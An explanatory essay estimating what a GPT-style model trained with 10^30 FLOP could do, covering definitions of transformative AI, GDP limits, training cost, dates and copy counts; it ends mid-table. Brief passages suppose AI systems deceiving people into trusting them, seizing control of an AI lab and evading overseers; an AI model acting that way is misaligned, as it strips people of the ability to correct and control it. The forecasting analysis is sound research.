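# How a GPT-style AI trained with 10^30 FLOP could transform the world, and the evidence for each route

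## The question and what "transformative" means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. Forecasters like the term because a system might have effects on that scale while lacking many human abilities, so the older question of when AI will reach "human level" may be the wrong one. Many forecasters start by estimating how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative system, and then when somebody could afford that many. Such an estimate gives the size of the system but doesn't explain how it would change the world.

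In 2021 a reader raised this gap with Daniel Kokotajlo, who was studying the likely timing of advanced AI for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Kokotajlo had published a thought experiment about what engineers could build with a trillion times more computing power than they had in 2020. It included vastly larger versions of a language model, "GPT-7", and a game-playing system, "OmegaStar". The reader accepted that such systems would be impressive but did not understand "through what mechanism" they would be transformative. The reader therefore could not judge, for example, how likely a GPT-style system trained with 10^30 operations was to be transformative.

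Kokotajlo answered briefly that he expected the systems to make plans, understand their own strategic situation, and be able to deceive people into thinking them trustworthy. Once widely deployed, they and their successors could automate a significant fraction of the economy and, in particular, speed up AI research. They could probably also gain power, for instance by taking control of a leading AI laboratory. The reader did not really disagree, but replied that Kokotajlo had not explained how something that had learned to play games or predict text would come to do any of this, or what signs people would see along the way. Kokotajlo agreed that such an account would be valuable but said he had not made it a priority. He suggested starting with a list of the skills such a system would need, then asking whether its training rewards them and whether the model is large enough, and trained for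 long enough, to acquire them.

### Compute, training and GPT-style systems

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The figure 10^30 FLOP is a total number of operations, not a speed, which would be measured in FLOP per second. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that a computer as powerful as the human brain would perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, give or take a factor of about 100. At 10^15 FLOP per second, performing 10^30 FLOP would take about 32 million years.

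Almost all of those operations go into adjusting the parameters of a neural network, which are the numbers that determine its output. The network computes that output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and a large model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the network some data, measures how wrong its prediction was, and changes every parameter slightly to make the error smaller. For text, the data come in tokens, which are words or parts of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so ten times the parameters with ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute.

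Running the finished model, which is called inference, takes only about two FLOP per parameter per token. The developer trains the model once and can then run as many copies as the available hardware allows, so a single training run can yield a whole workforce.

In 2021 "GPT-style" meant something like GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token of text, using about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and 10^30 FLOP is roughly three million times as much. When a user typed the beginning of a document, the model continued it. It could translate, answer questions and write short programs this way, but it did nothing without a prompt.

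The term now covers more. Developers still begin with prediction, then train the model further to follow instructions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Models trained this way reason at length before they answer. Other software gives them tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and calls them repeatedly so that they can pursue a goal over many steps. A model used this way is called an agent, and several agents can divide a job between them. Kokotajlo had imagined something similar in 2021, a "bureaucracy" of calls to GPT-7 in which some calls split up a task and others did the parts. Part of the missing story is therefore that developers trained models directly to plan and act, instead of waiting for these abilities to emerge from text prediction.

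Training methods improve over time, so 10^30 FLOP spent with today's methods would not produce the same system as 10^30 FLOP spent with those of 2020. Forecasters account for this by using effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* takes its definition from researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. They define progress in effective compute as the increase in scale that would have given the same performance without any innovation. If new methods reach a given performance with a tenth of the compute, a training run of 10^29 FLOP using them counts as 10^30 FLOP measured against the old methods. Any claim about what 10^30 FLOP would achieve therefore needs a base year for the methods, which people often leave out.

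### Five ways to define a transformation

The definition that most later writers start from is that of Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Transformative AI, in this sense, is AI that sets off a change at least as large as the one that farming brought, or the one that industry brought. Because that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which a system can meet in any of these ways:

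- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but neither strictly implies the other. The first two items in the detailed definition also concern what a system can do, whereas the rough definition concerns how AI has changed the world.

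Readers tended to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" was meant to describe. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed far more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

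In her interview with Filan, Cotra called AI transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. For forecasting, she narrowed this to a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran copies of it everywhere. Such a model could lack some human abilities, and could even be somewhat less capable than a human overall.

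Doubling times are easier to picture than growth rates. An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | about 23 years | 2 times |
| 10% | about 7 years | 11 times |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | about 700 times |

Explosive growth means growth of around 30% a year or more. Cotra's doubling every two and a half years equals 32% a year.

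Matthew Barnett's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (Epoch AI, 2023) defines transformative AI by measurable thresholds. It arrives in the first year in which world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30%, or in which fewer than one billion people remain alive. Output is the main criterion because Barnett expects the automation of labour to be AI's most important effect. The energy threshold is included in case the statistics badly mismeasure output, and the population threshold covers catastrophes in which AI takes over without an economic boom. Measuring against the previous peak sensibly excludes an economy that is only recovering from a crash. However, the thresholds do not require AI to be the cause, so a nuclear war unrelated to AI that killed seven and a half billion people would count as the arrival of transformative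 AI.

All of these set one bar, at the height of the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a scale instead. Common to every level is practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. That alone is a low bar (one of their examples of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard), so they add breadth and extremity:

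- Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war.
- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a broad rise in productivity is a key sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI is also extreme enough to bend the long-run measures of human progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that people had thought irreversible.

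Karnofsky and Cotra mean only the last of these. Two people can therefore agree that AI will be "transformative" while one is thinking of a change like electricity and the other of a change like the end of farming as most people's occupation. People who argue about whether AI is already transformative are often using different definitions.

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the day that matters is the "point of no return", when people trying to reduce the risks from AI lose most of their ability to do so. This could come years before any AI governs anything. In one of the examples, a laboratory still controls its superhuman system, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe and competitors are about to release their own. In another, weak AI earns so much money that slowing it down has become politically impossible. People may also lose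 their ability to reduce the risks gradually, which makes the date hard to fix even in hindsight. This definition covers only one kind of transformation. If AI cured most diseases and multiplied incomes while people kept firm control of it, the world would be transformed without passing any point of no return.

### Two test cases

The definitions give different results when the economy and the rest of life change by different amounts. Suppose AI gives everyone an excellent doctor, tutor and adviser at almost no cost. People live longer and spend their days differently, but measured GDP still grows at 3% a year. Or suppose an AI system, or a small group using one, takes lasting control of the major governments while production continues much as usual.

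| Definition | Daily life changes, GDP barely moves | AI seizes control, GDP stays flat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky's comparison with past revolutions | Possibly, as a matter of judgement | Probably, if control is lasting |
| Cotra's tenfold growth | No | No, going by measured growth |
| Barnett's thresholds | Only if energy use jumps by 30% | Only if fewer than a billion people survive |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale | Yes, at the middle level or above | Yes, at the narrow level or above |
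| Kokotajlo's point of no return | No | Yes |

Barnett wrote the population threshold with takeovers in mind, but a takeover that leaves most people alive would not meet it. Cotra's entry also needs a qualification, because her written definition, which Kokotajlo quotes in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. Read literally, the definition tests what the software could do for growth, so a system that seized control in a flat economy might meet it. But then nobody could verify the result from economic statistics, and being able to do that was most of the appeal of using growth.

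Kokotajlo considers the objection that GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure, and answers that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong thing. That seems right for deciding what "transformative" should mean, but less so for testing whether a transformation is under way, which requires something to measure. So it is reasonable to keep Karnofsky's comparison as the definition and treat explosive growth as one possible sign of transformation.

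### Why GDP can miss a transformation

Part of the trouble is that GDP might lag behind what AI can do. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It puts a 25% chance on a gap of less than three years and a 50% chance on less than ten. These are one writer's guesses, but they show how long the lag might be even in the view of someone who takes capable AI quite seriously. Regulation can lengthen the delay. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing sectors such as housing and medicine, in which case very powerful tools could exist without making everybody rich.

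A deeper difficulty would remain even if everyone adopted AI at once. It concerns what real GDP is. The economist Philip Trammell sets it out in Trammell (2026), *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. Leaving saving, government and trade aside, real growth is an average of how fast the quantity of each good grows, weighted by the share of spending that goes to it:

growth = (share of good 1 × growth of good 1) + (share of good 2 × growth of good 2) + …

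The more abundant AI makes a good, the less that good may count toward total growth, because abundant goods usually become cheap and people may spend less of their income on them. In a hypothetical economy where AI makes a fifth of what people buy grow at 30% a year and the rest grows at 3%, total growth is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3% = 8.4%. If the fast-growing goods fall from a fifth of spending to a twentieth, total growth drops to about 4.4%, even though those goods are still growing at 30%.

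Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, the quantity of which grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1% a year. People are better off, because they have music as well as all the food they would have had anyway. Yet spending shifts towards the scarce new good, and measured growth sinks from 5% towards 1%. If the quartets later vanish, real GDP falls and ends up lower than if nobody had ever invented them, even though the amount of food is the same. Something similar has already happened with old books. Anyone can open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but this huge increase in output hardly affects measured growth because readers spend their money on new books.

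Economists have long known that GDP leaves out free software, home cooking and leisure, and they have ways to correct for this. One project, GDP-B, surveys people about how much money they would accept to give up a free product, and adds that benefit to GDP. Trammell regards such gaps as repairable in principle. The string-quartet problem is not, because it arises from people having different tastes and changing what they buy as they get richer. If everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending in the same proportions at every income, the index would not have this problem. The problem also does not depend on there being some job that only humans can do. Trammell thinks that even with robots that could make anything, including more robots, prosperity could explode without GDP doing so, or the reverse.

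Trammell accepts that richer countries are better places to live than poorer ones, and that the same holds for richer decades within a country. The claim about growth figures concerns comparisons between possible futures. It rests on deliberately simple examples, and Trammell does not estimate how likely each future is. Growth of 30% a year would therefore still be strong evidence that something very large had happened, while growth of 3% would be much weaker evidence that nothing had.

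### Four routes

Kokotajlo's short answer gave three routes to transformation: automating the economy, speeding up AI research, and gaining power. Karnofsky's detailed definition also includes labour and power, and adds science and technology. His later *Forecasting transformative AI* focuses mainly on scientific and technological advance. Together these sources give four routes, and GDP is not the best measure for every one of them.

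The first route is replacing labour across the economy. The strongest evidence for it would be a sustained fall in workers' share of output, together with faster growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as AI that makes machines a close enough substitute for workers to drive growth on their own, and find that both changes then follow under almost any standard assumptions. The labour share has been roughly constant through the industrial era, so a large fall would be easy to notice. Because the labour share compares two sums of money from the same year, it also avoids the problem of adding up quantities across time. The strongest evidence against this route would be a decade or so in which AI could do most paid tasks more cheaply than people, but neither the labour share nor growth changed much.

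There would be strong evidence for the route of speeding up AI research if better methods began to halve the compute needed to reach a given performance much more often, while a laboratory's staff and computing power grew no faster than before. If AI came to do most of the research work and the halving time stayed the same, something other than researchers' labour, perhaps the compute for experiments, would have to be limiting progress.

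Science and technology more broadly would be speeding up if AI systems, with little human help, developed a major technology that people then used widely. A weaker sign would be a shorter time from idea to working product in fields that depend on physical experiments. If there were many more proofs, papers and candidate designs, but drugs and machines reached people no sooner than before, that would count against a broad speedup.

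The remaining route is a shift of power, and growth figures are almost useless for judging it. The decisive evidence for it would be a case where AI let a small group, or an AI system itself, take control that they could not otherwise have won and that nobody else could reverse. Because that evidence might come too late to be useful, smaller failures of control, such as a system evading its overseers, count for more here than on the other routes. Evidence against this route is harder to find. The best would be a long period in which very capable systems were widely used under several rival owners, while courts, voters and governments repeatedly showed that they could still overrule those owners and shut the systems down.

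## Size, date and number of copies of a 10^30 FLOP model

No publicly known model has been trained with anything close to 10^30 FLOP. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so Epoch AI estimates it from the number of parameters and training tokens, from the number of chips and days, or, if those are unknown, from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried estimating from test scores on models whose compute it already knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

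| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | How many times larger 10^30 is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 48,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 16,000 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2,000 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | perhaps 10^27 | 1,000 |

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), had the largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings. The figure for Anthropic's Mythos is much less well supported. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed it from how much computing power Anthropic had. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which quotes the guess, notes that it fits the longer trend.

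### How large the model would be

A training run with N parameters and D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. The same budget could therefore pay for a large model trained on little data or a small one trained on a lot. In 2022 DeepMind's experiments with a model called Chinchilla suggested that parameters and data should grow in step, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Setting D = 20N gives:

10^30 = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

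N = √(10^30 / 120) ≈ 91 trillion parameters

D = 20N ≈ 1.8 quadrillion tokens

That is about 500 times as many parameters as GPT-3 had. Finding enough data would be harder. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts the stock of public human-written text at between 100 trillion and 1 quadrillion tokens, so the run would need 2 to 18 times that amount.

A real model would probably look different, partly because developers now build sparse models, also known as mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. For these models, the N in the formula counts only the active parameters, those used for a given token, and the full model may be many times larger. Sparse models also do best with more data per active parameter. Suppose the full model is 30 times the size of its active part and trains best on 240 tokens per active parameter, which are plausible but uncertain values.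 Then 10^30 FLOP gives 26 trillion active parameters, about 790 trillion in total, and 6.3 quadrillion tokens. Sparsity therefore reduces the compute needed to run the model but worsens the data shortage.

If there isn't enough data, the developer can train on the same text several times, or make the model larger than would otherwise be best. With 400 trillion tokens, each used twice, 10^30 FLOP would train a dense model of 208 trillion parameters. Generating each token would then take more than twice as much compute as with the 91-trillion-parameter version.

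Images, video and audio could add a great deal of data, though it is unclear how much a model learns from a token of video compared with a token of text. Models can also write their own training data. According to Epoch, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. Generating 1.8 quadrillion tokens at that rate would take 50 years, but a developer with the hardware for a 10^30 FLOP run could generate text far faster.

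Reinforcement learning needs even less human data. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, generated trillions of tokens of attempts from tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and answers. Generating the attempts takes compute, as does training on them, and much of the generated text may be thrown away. If half of the 10^30 FLOP went into reinforcement learning, the other half would support a dense model of about 65 trillion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio. So a 10^30 FLOP model could have anywhere from a few tens of trillions to a couple of hundred trillion active parameters.

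### Chips, power and money

A 100-day training run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so reaching 10^30 FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP per second. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they average 40% of their rated speed, their combined rated speed would have to be about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP per second.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes one of the largest data centres now running, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis. It has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s (Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit), or 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Its computing equipment draws 946 megawatts, and the site cost about $35.8 billion. The 100-day run would need roughly 130 such sites, which together would have the computing power of 146 million H100s, draw 124 gigawatts and cost $4.7 trillion.

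For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so the run would need around ten times the world total at that time. It would also draw about a quarter of average US electricity generation.

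The hardware would still be useful afterwards, so the run itself would cost less than $4.7 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Scaling both figures up 2,000 times to 10^30 FLOP gives about $1 trillion and 620 terawatt-hours, or an average draw of about 260 gigawatts over 100 days. This draw is higher because the estimate uses older chips and includes the power for cooling.

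These figures fall if the developer waits for better chips or lets the run go on longer. Epoch AI finds that computing power per dollar improves about 1.35 times a year. It also calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little sense, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. Energy efficiency has improved about 1.28 times a year. Carrying both trends forward gives:

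| Run of 10^30 FLOP | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Hardware cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 days, 2026 hardware | 146 million | 124 GW | $4.7 trillion |
| 9 months, 2026 hardware | 54 million | 46 GW | $1.7 trillion |
| 9 months, 2031 hardware | 54 million | 13 GW | $0.4 trillion |

The project in the last row would still be enormous, but a very rich company could conceivably pay for it. The row leaves out the experiments that developers do before committing to a large run. In 2024 these used more of OpenAI's research compute than the final training runs did. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites experiments as one reason companies stopped racing to train ever larger base models for a while. It adds that Grok 4, despite its record amount of training data, did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. A developer that spent its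 whole budget on one run with mediocre methods might get a disappointing model.

### When somebody could train it

The simplest forecast extrapolates the training compute of the largest language models, which has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Reaching 10^30 FLOP requires about 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4, released in July 2025. At fivefold growth a year, that would take ln 2,000 / ln 5 = 4.7 years, until spring 2030.

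That date depends heavily on the starting point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by about 3,000 by 2030. Starting from Grok 4, that would give 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP. *AI in 2030* assumes almost the same growth but expects only 10^29 FLOP, which it describes as 1,000 times the compute of today's largest models. Its starting point must therefore be around 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. Growing from 10^29 in 2030 to 10^30 would take about another year and a half.

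A trend can only continue if the chips, electricity and data exist. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of these would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Room for 10^30? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | No |
| Power across many US sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | Only near the top |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | Just short on the central estimate |
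| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Probably |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Yes |

The delays arise because a network's layers have to run in sequence, and each training step has to wait for the one before. Adding chips doesn't remove these waits. Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and that power would be the first limit they reached. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, as Epoch assumed, a 10^30 FLOP run would follow a little over a year later.

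The hardware figures above give a similar answer. In its later report, Epoch expects the largest runs to draw about 10 gigawatts in 2030. If chips keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate, a 100-day run at that power in 2030 would deliver about 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP. If power per run then stayed at 10 gigawatts, a 100-day run would not reach 10^30 FLOP until about 2036, through more efficient chips alone. A nine-month run would reach it around 2032.

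Growth may be slower than fivefold a year. Part of the past increase came from longer training runs. Their length has grown by about 1.4 times a year and, if that continues, will reach the nine-month limit around 2027. Without that contribution, fivefold growth becomes about 3.6-fold. The supply of chips is growing more slowly still. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year. Training runs can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely. If Greenblatt's guess about Mythos is right, the largest run grew at about the same rate as the supply, doubling in the nine months after Grok 4.

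If slower chip deliveries delay a run of 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP until 2031, and the largest run then doubles each year, a 10^30 FLOP run arrives in 2033. A date between 2031 and 2034 seems the most reasonable guess. Reaching 10^30 by 2030 would require nearly everything to stay on trend, and a fall in investment could push the date back much further.

### Effective compute: the same number in 2020 terms

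All of these dates are for raw operations, but Kokotajlo's reader asked in 2021 and probably had the methods of that time in mind. If better methods have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year since 2020, the same performance takes 3^6 = 729 times less compute in 2026. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026 then matches one of about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, so models about as good as the reader's hypothetical one may already exist. If that rate continues, a run of 10^30 raw FLOP in 2031 would match one of nearly 2 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods.

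The threefold rate comes mainly from Epoch AI's statistical study of several hundred language models released between 2012 and 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two other figures alongside this one: about fourfold a year, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about threefold, from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last figure gives the threefold rate less support because it measures the falling cost of running models, not of training them. Epoch's summary of its study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, also warns that methods and compute improved together, making their effects hard to separate.

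Other estimates differ enormously. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability, and finds that this falls about 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates for the first stage of training whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess, which also covers later stages such as reinforcement learning, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Over six years those differences compound:

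| Gain per year | Gain over six years | What 10^27 FLOP in 2026 counts as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 64 | 6 × 10^28 |
| 3 times | 729 | 7 × 10^29 |
| 10 times | 1 million | 10^33 |
| 50 times | 16 billion | 2 × 10^37 |

The interval covers more than eight orders of magnitude. It was probably not meant to apply to every year since 2020, but even the lower half of the table leaves the answer very uncertain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b allows a more direct comparison. This small model used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores much higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Epoch estimates from this comparison that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year, which fits the threefold figure well, although MMLU is only one test.

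Using a single multiplier at all is also a problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Epoch's study found between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. The improvements they tested saved less than a factor of ten in total. Combining them gave a 7.9-fold saving, compared with the 21.7-fold saving expected from multiplying their separate effects.

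Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token after another, with transformers, the design behind every GPT model. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They attribute 88% of the gain they can explain (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data combined. That figure is an extrapolation to the compute that was on trend for notable models in 2023, which was well below that of the largest runs.

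GPT-3 was already a transformer, so the largest single gain came before 2020 and should not be counted again when 2020 is the base year. A threefold rate that includes it may overstate progress since then. But the experiments did not test better training data or reinforcement learning, and Epoch's newsletter suggests that better data account for much of the recent improvement. The experiments were also tiny, and the results for LSTMs were extrapolated across more than five orders of magnitude. Today's largest runs are plausibly near 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms, but the true figure could easily be ten times lower or many times higher.

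### How many copies it could run

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, estimates how many copies of a model its owner could run with the compute used to train it. It assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second, a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. The training compute would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compares this with a world working-age population of about 5 billion.

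The 91-trillion-parameter model gives a much lower number. It needs two FLOP per parameter for each token, or 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP per token. If human thought runs at roughly 10 tokens a second, a copy working at that pace uses 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP per second. The compute used for training is then enough to run about 17 million copies for a year.

The formulas also show where the difference comes from. Training costs 6ND and producing a token costs 2N, so the training budget always pays for 3D tokens, whatever the size of the model. At 10 tokens a second a copy produces about 316 million tokens a year, and therefore:

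copy-years = 3D / 316 million

The number of copies depends only on how many tokens the model trained on. Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run one copy, at the same 10 tokens a second, implies a model with only 5 trillion active parameters. That model would have to train on 33 quadrillion tokens to use 10^30 FLOP.

| Model trained with 10^30 FLOP | Active parameters | Training tokens | Copy-years |
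| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short of data | 208 trillion | 0.8 quadrillion | 8 million |
| Chinchilla ratio | 91 trillion | 1.8 quadrillion | 17 million |
| Sparse, with enough data | 26 trillion | 6.3 quadrillion | 60 million |
| Karnofsky's inputs | 5 trillion | 33 quadrillion | 300 million |

The simple rule doesn't hold for reinforcement learning, because generating attempts uses compute without adding as many tokens to learn from. For a model at the Chinchilla ratio, the number of copy-years grows with the square root of training compute, so a 10^28 FLOP model would get about 1.7 million. GPT-3's training compute would have been enough for fewer than 3,000. Tens of millions is therefore a better guess for a 10^30 FLOP model than several hundred million, unless the model is unusually small for its training compute.

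A copy-year is the work one copy does in a year. If training took 100 days, the same hardware could do 17 million copy-years of work in another 100 days by running about 63 million copies at once. The owner could also run fewer copies at higher speed by spreading each over more chips, though this wastes some capacity.

The count is based on arithmetic alone, but memory often matters more. Stored at four bits per parameter, the 91-trillion-parameter model takes up 46 terabytes, which would fill about 570 H100s. The sparse version, with 790 trillion parameters in total, would fill nearly 5,000. Many copies can share one set of stored parameters, but each needs more memory for the text it is working on. Chips also have to fetch the parameters from memory repeatedly to write new tokens, and with very large models this may take longer than the calculations. This could cut the number of copies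 by half or more. Better hardware can raise it again. Epoch finds that over the past year the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Ten tokens a second is also a guess. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before giving a short answer. If a copy needed 100 tokens a second to keep up with one worker, 17 million copy-years would shrink to 1.7 million. The owner would also want to use some of its hardware to train the next model; in 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users. But if the cost of running a model of given ability keeps falling threefold a year through better methods alone, the same hardware could run three times as many equally able copies a year later.

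Finally, copies of one model make the same mistakes because they share the same gaps in knowledge and blind spots, even when they work on different tasks with different instructions. Among 17 million people, training and experience vary widely, so one person often notices what another has missed. Asking a thousand copies to check an answer may add little if the first copy got it wrong for a reason they all share.

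## Estimates of whether 10^30 FLOP is enough

Tens of millions of copies of the model would change little if each could only write passable emails. Nobody can test a 10^30 FLOP model yet, so forecasters have estimated its abilities from the scores of smaller models, from the brain and from the mathematics of prediction. Kokotajlo instead asked what people could build with far more compute. These estimates all assume the methods of some year between 2020 and 2023. The same 10^30 FLOP would produce a much more capable model with the methods of 2031, about when somebody might be able to afford that much compute.

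### Extending the trend in test scores

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden started from OpenAI's tests of eight models, the largest of which was GPT-3. The tests fell into 11 categories, including translation, general knowledge, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the models saw a few worked examples before answering. Finnveden put all the results on one scale:

normalised score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

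Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options per question, so guessing gets 25%, and the best possible accuracy is 95%. A model that answers 60% correctly has a normalised score of 35/70, or 50%.

Finnveden plotted these scores against loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Plotting them against model size would have been misleading, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, more than was efficient for the small ones. Finnveden then used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, to calculate the compute needed to reach each lower loss. Most categories improved steadily and at similar rates. Finnveden extended these trends with straight lines and with S-shaped curves that flatten near a perfect score.

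Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores on the tests would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, and that five or six would more likely than not be enough. Five or six orders of magnitude is 3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, so a 10^30 FLOP model would exceed that range even with 2020 methods. He expected such a model to make it quite easy to automate customer service, scheduling and booking, and routine research help such as finding citations or errors in code. He thought it would probably not automate most of the economy. None of the tests required a long-term plan or a new scientific idea, or stretched the limits of human ability.

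Finnveden later checked the curves against new models. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), he added PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Its average score fell on the curve he had fitted to the GPT-3 family, with some categories above their trends and others below. This was slightly disappointing, since two years of better methods should have put it above the curve. A year later, OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks, and their average was also on trend. GPT-4 did better than expected at grade-school science questions and worse at working out what pronouns refer to.

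Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data also reduced the estimated compute needed to reach the target. Using the new scaling law, Finnveden estimated that an average score of 90% would take about one order of magnitude more compute than the models of 2023, and 95% about three. Counting from GPT-4, that is roughly 2 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Grok 4's training compute exceeded the first figure. The trend held up well, but these tests are too easy to distinguish a 10^30 FLOP model from a much smaller one.

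### Comparing training with the brain

People were using the brain as a yardstick long before GPT-3. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, based on how many operations per second the brain performs. In 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to *train* something like a brain. It considered six possible answers, and Epoch AI's guide to the report gives their medians and weights:

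| Anchor | What sets the compute needed | Weight | Median FLOP, 2020 methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 15% | 10^32 |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from hours or days at a time | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
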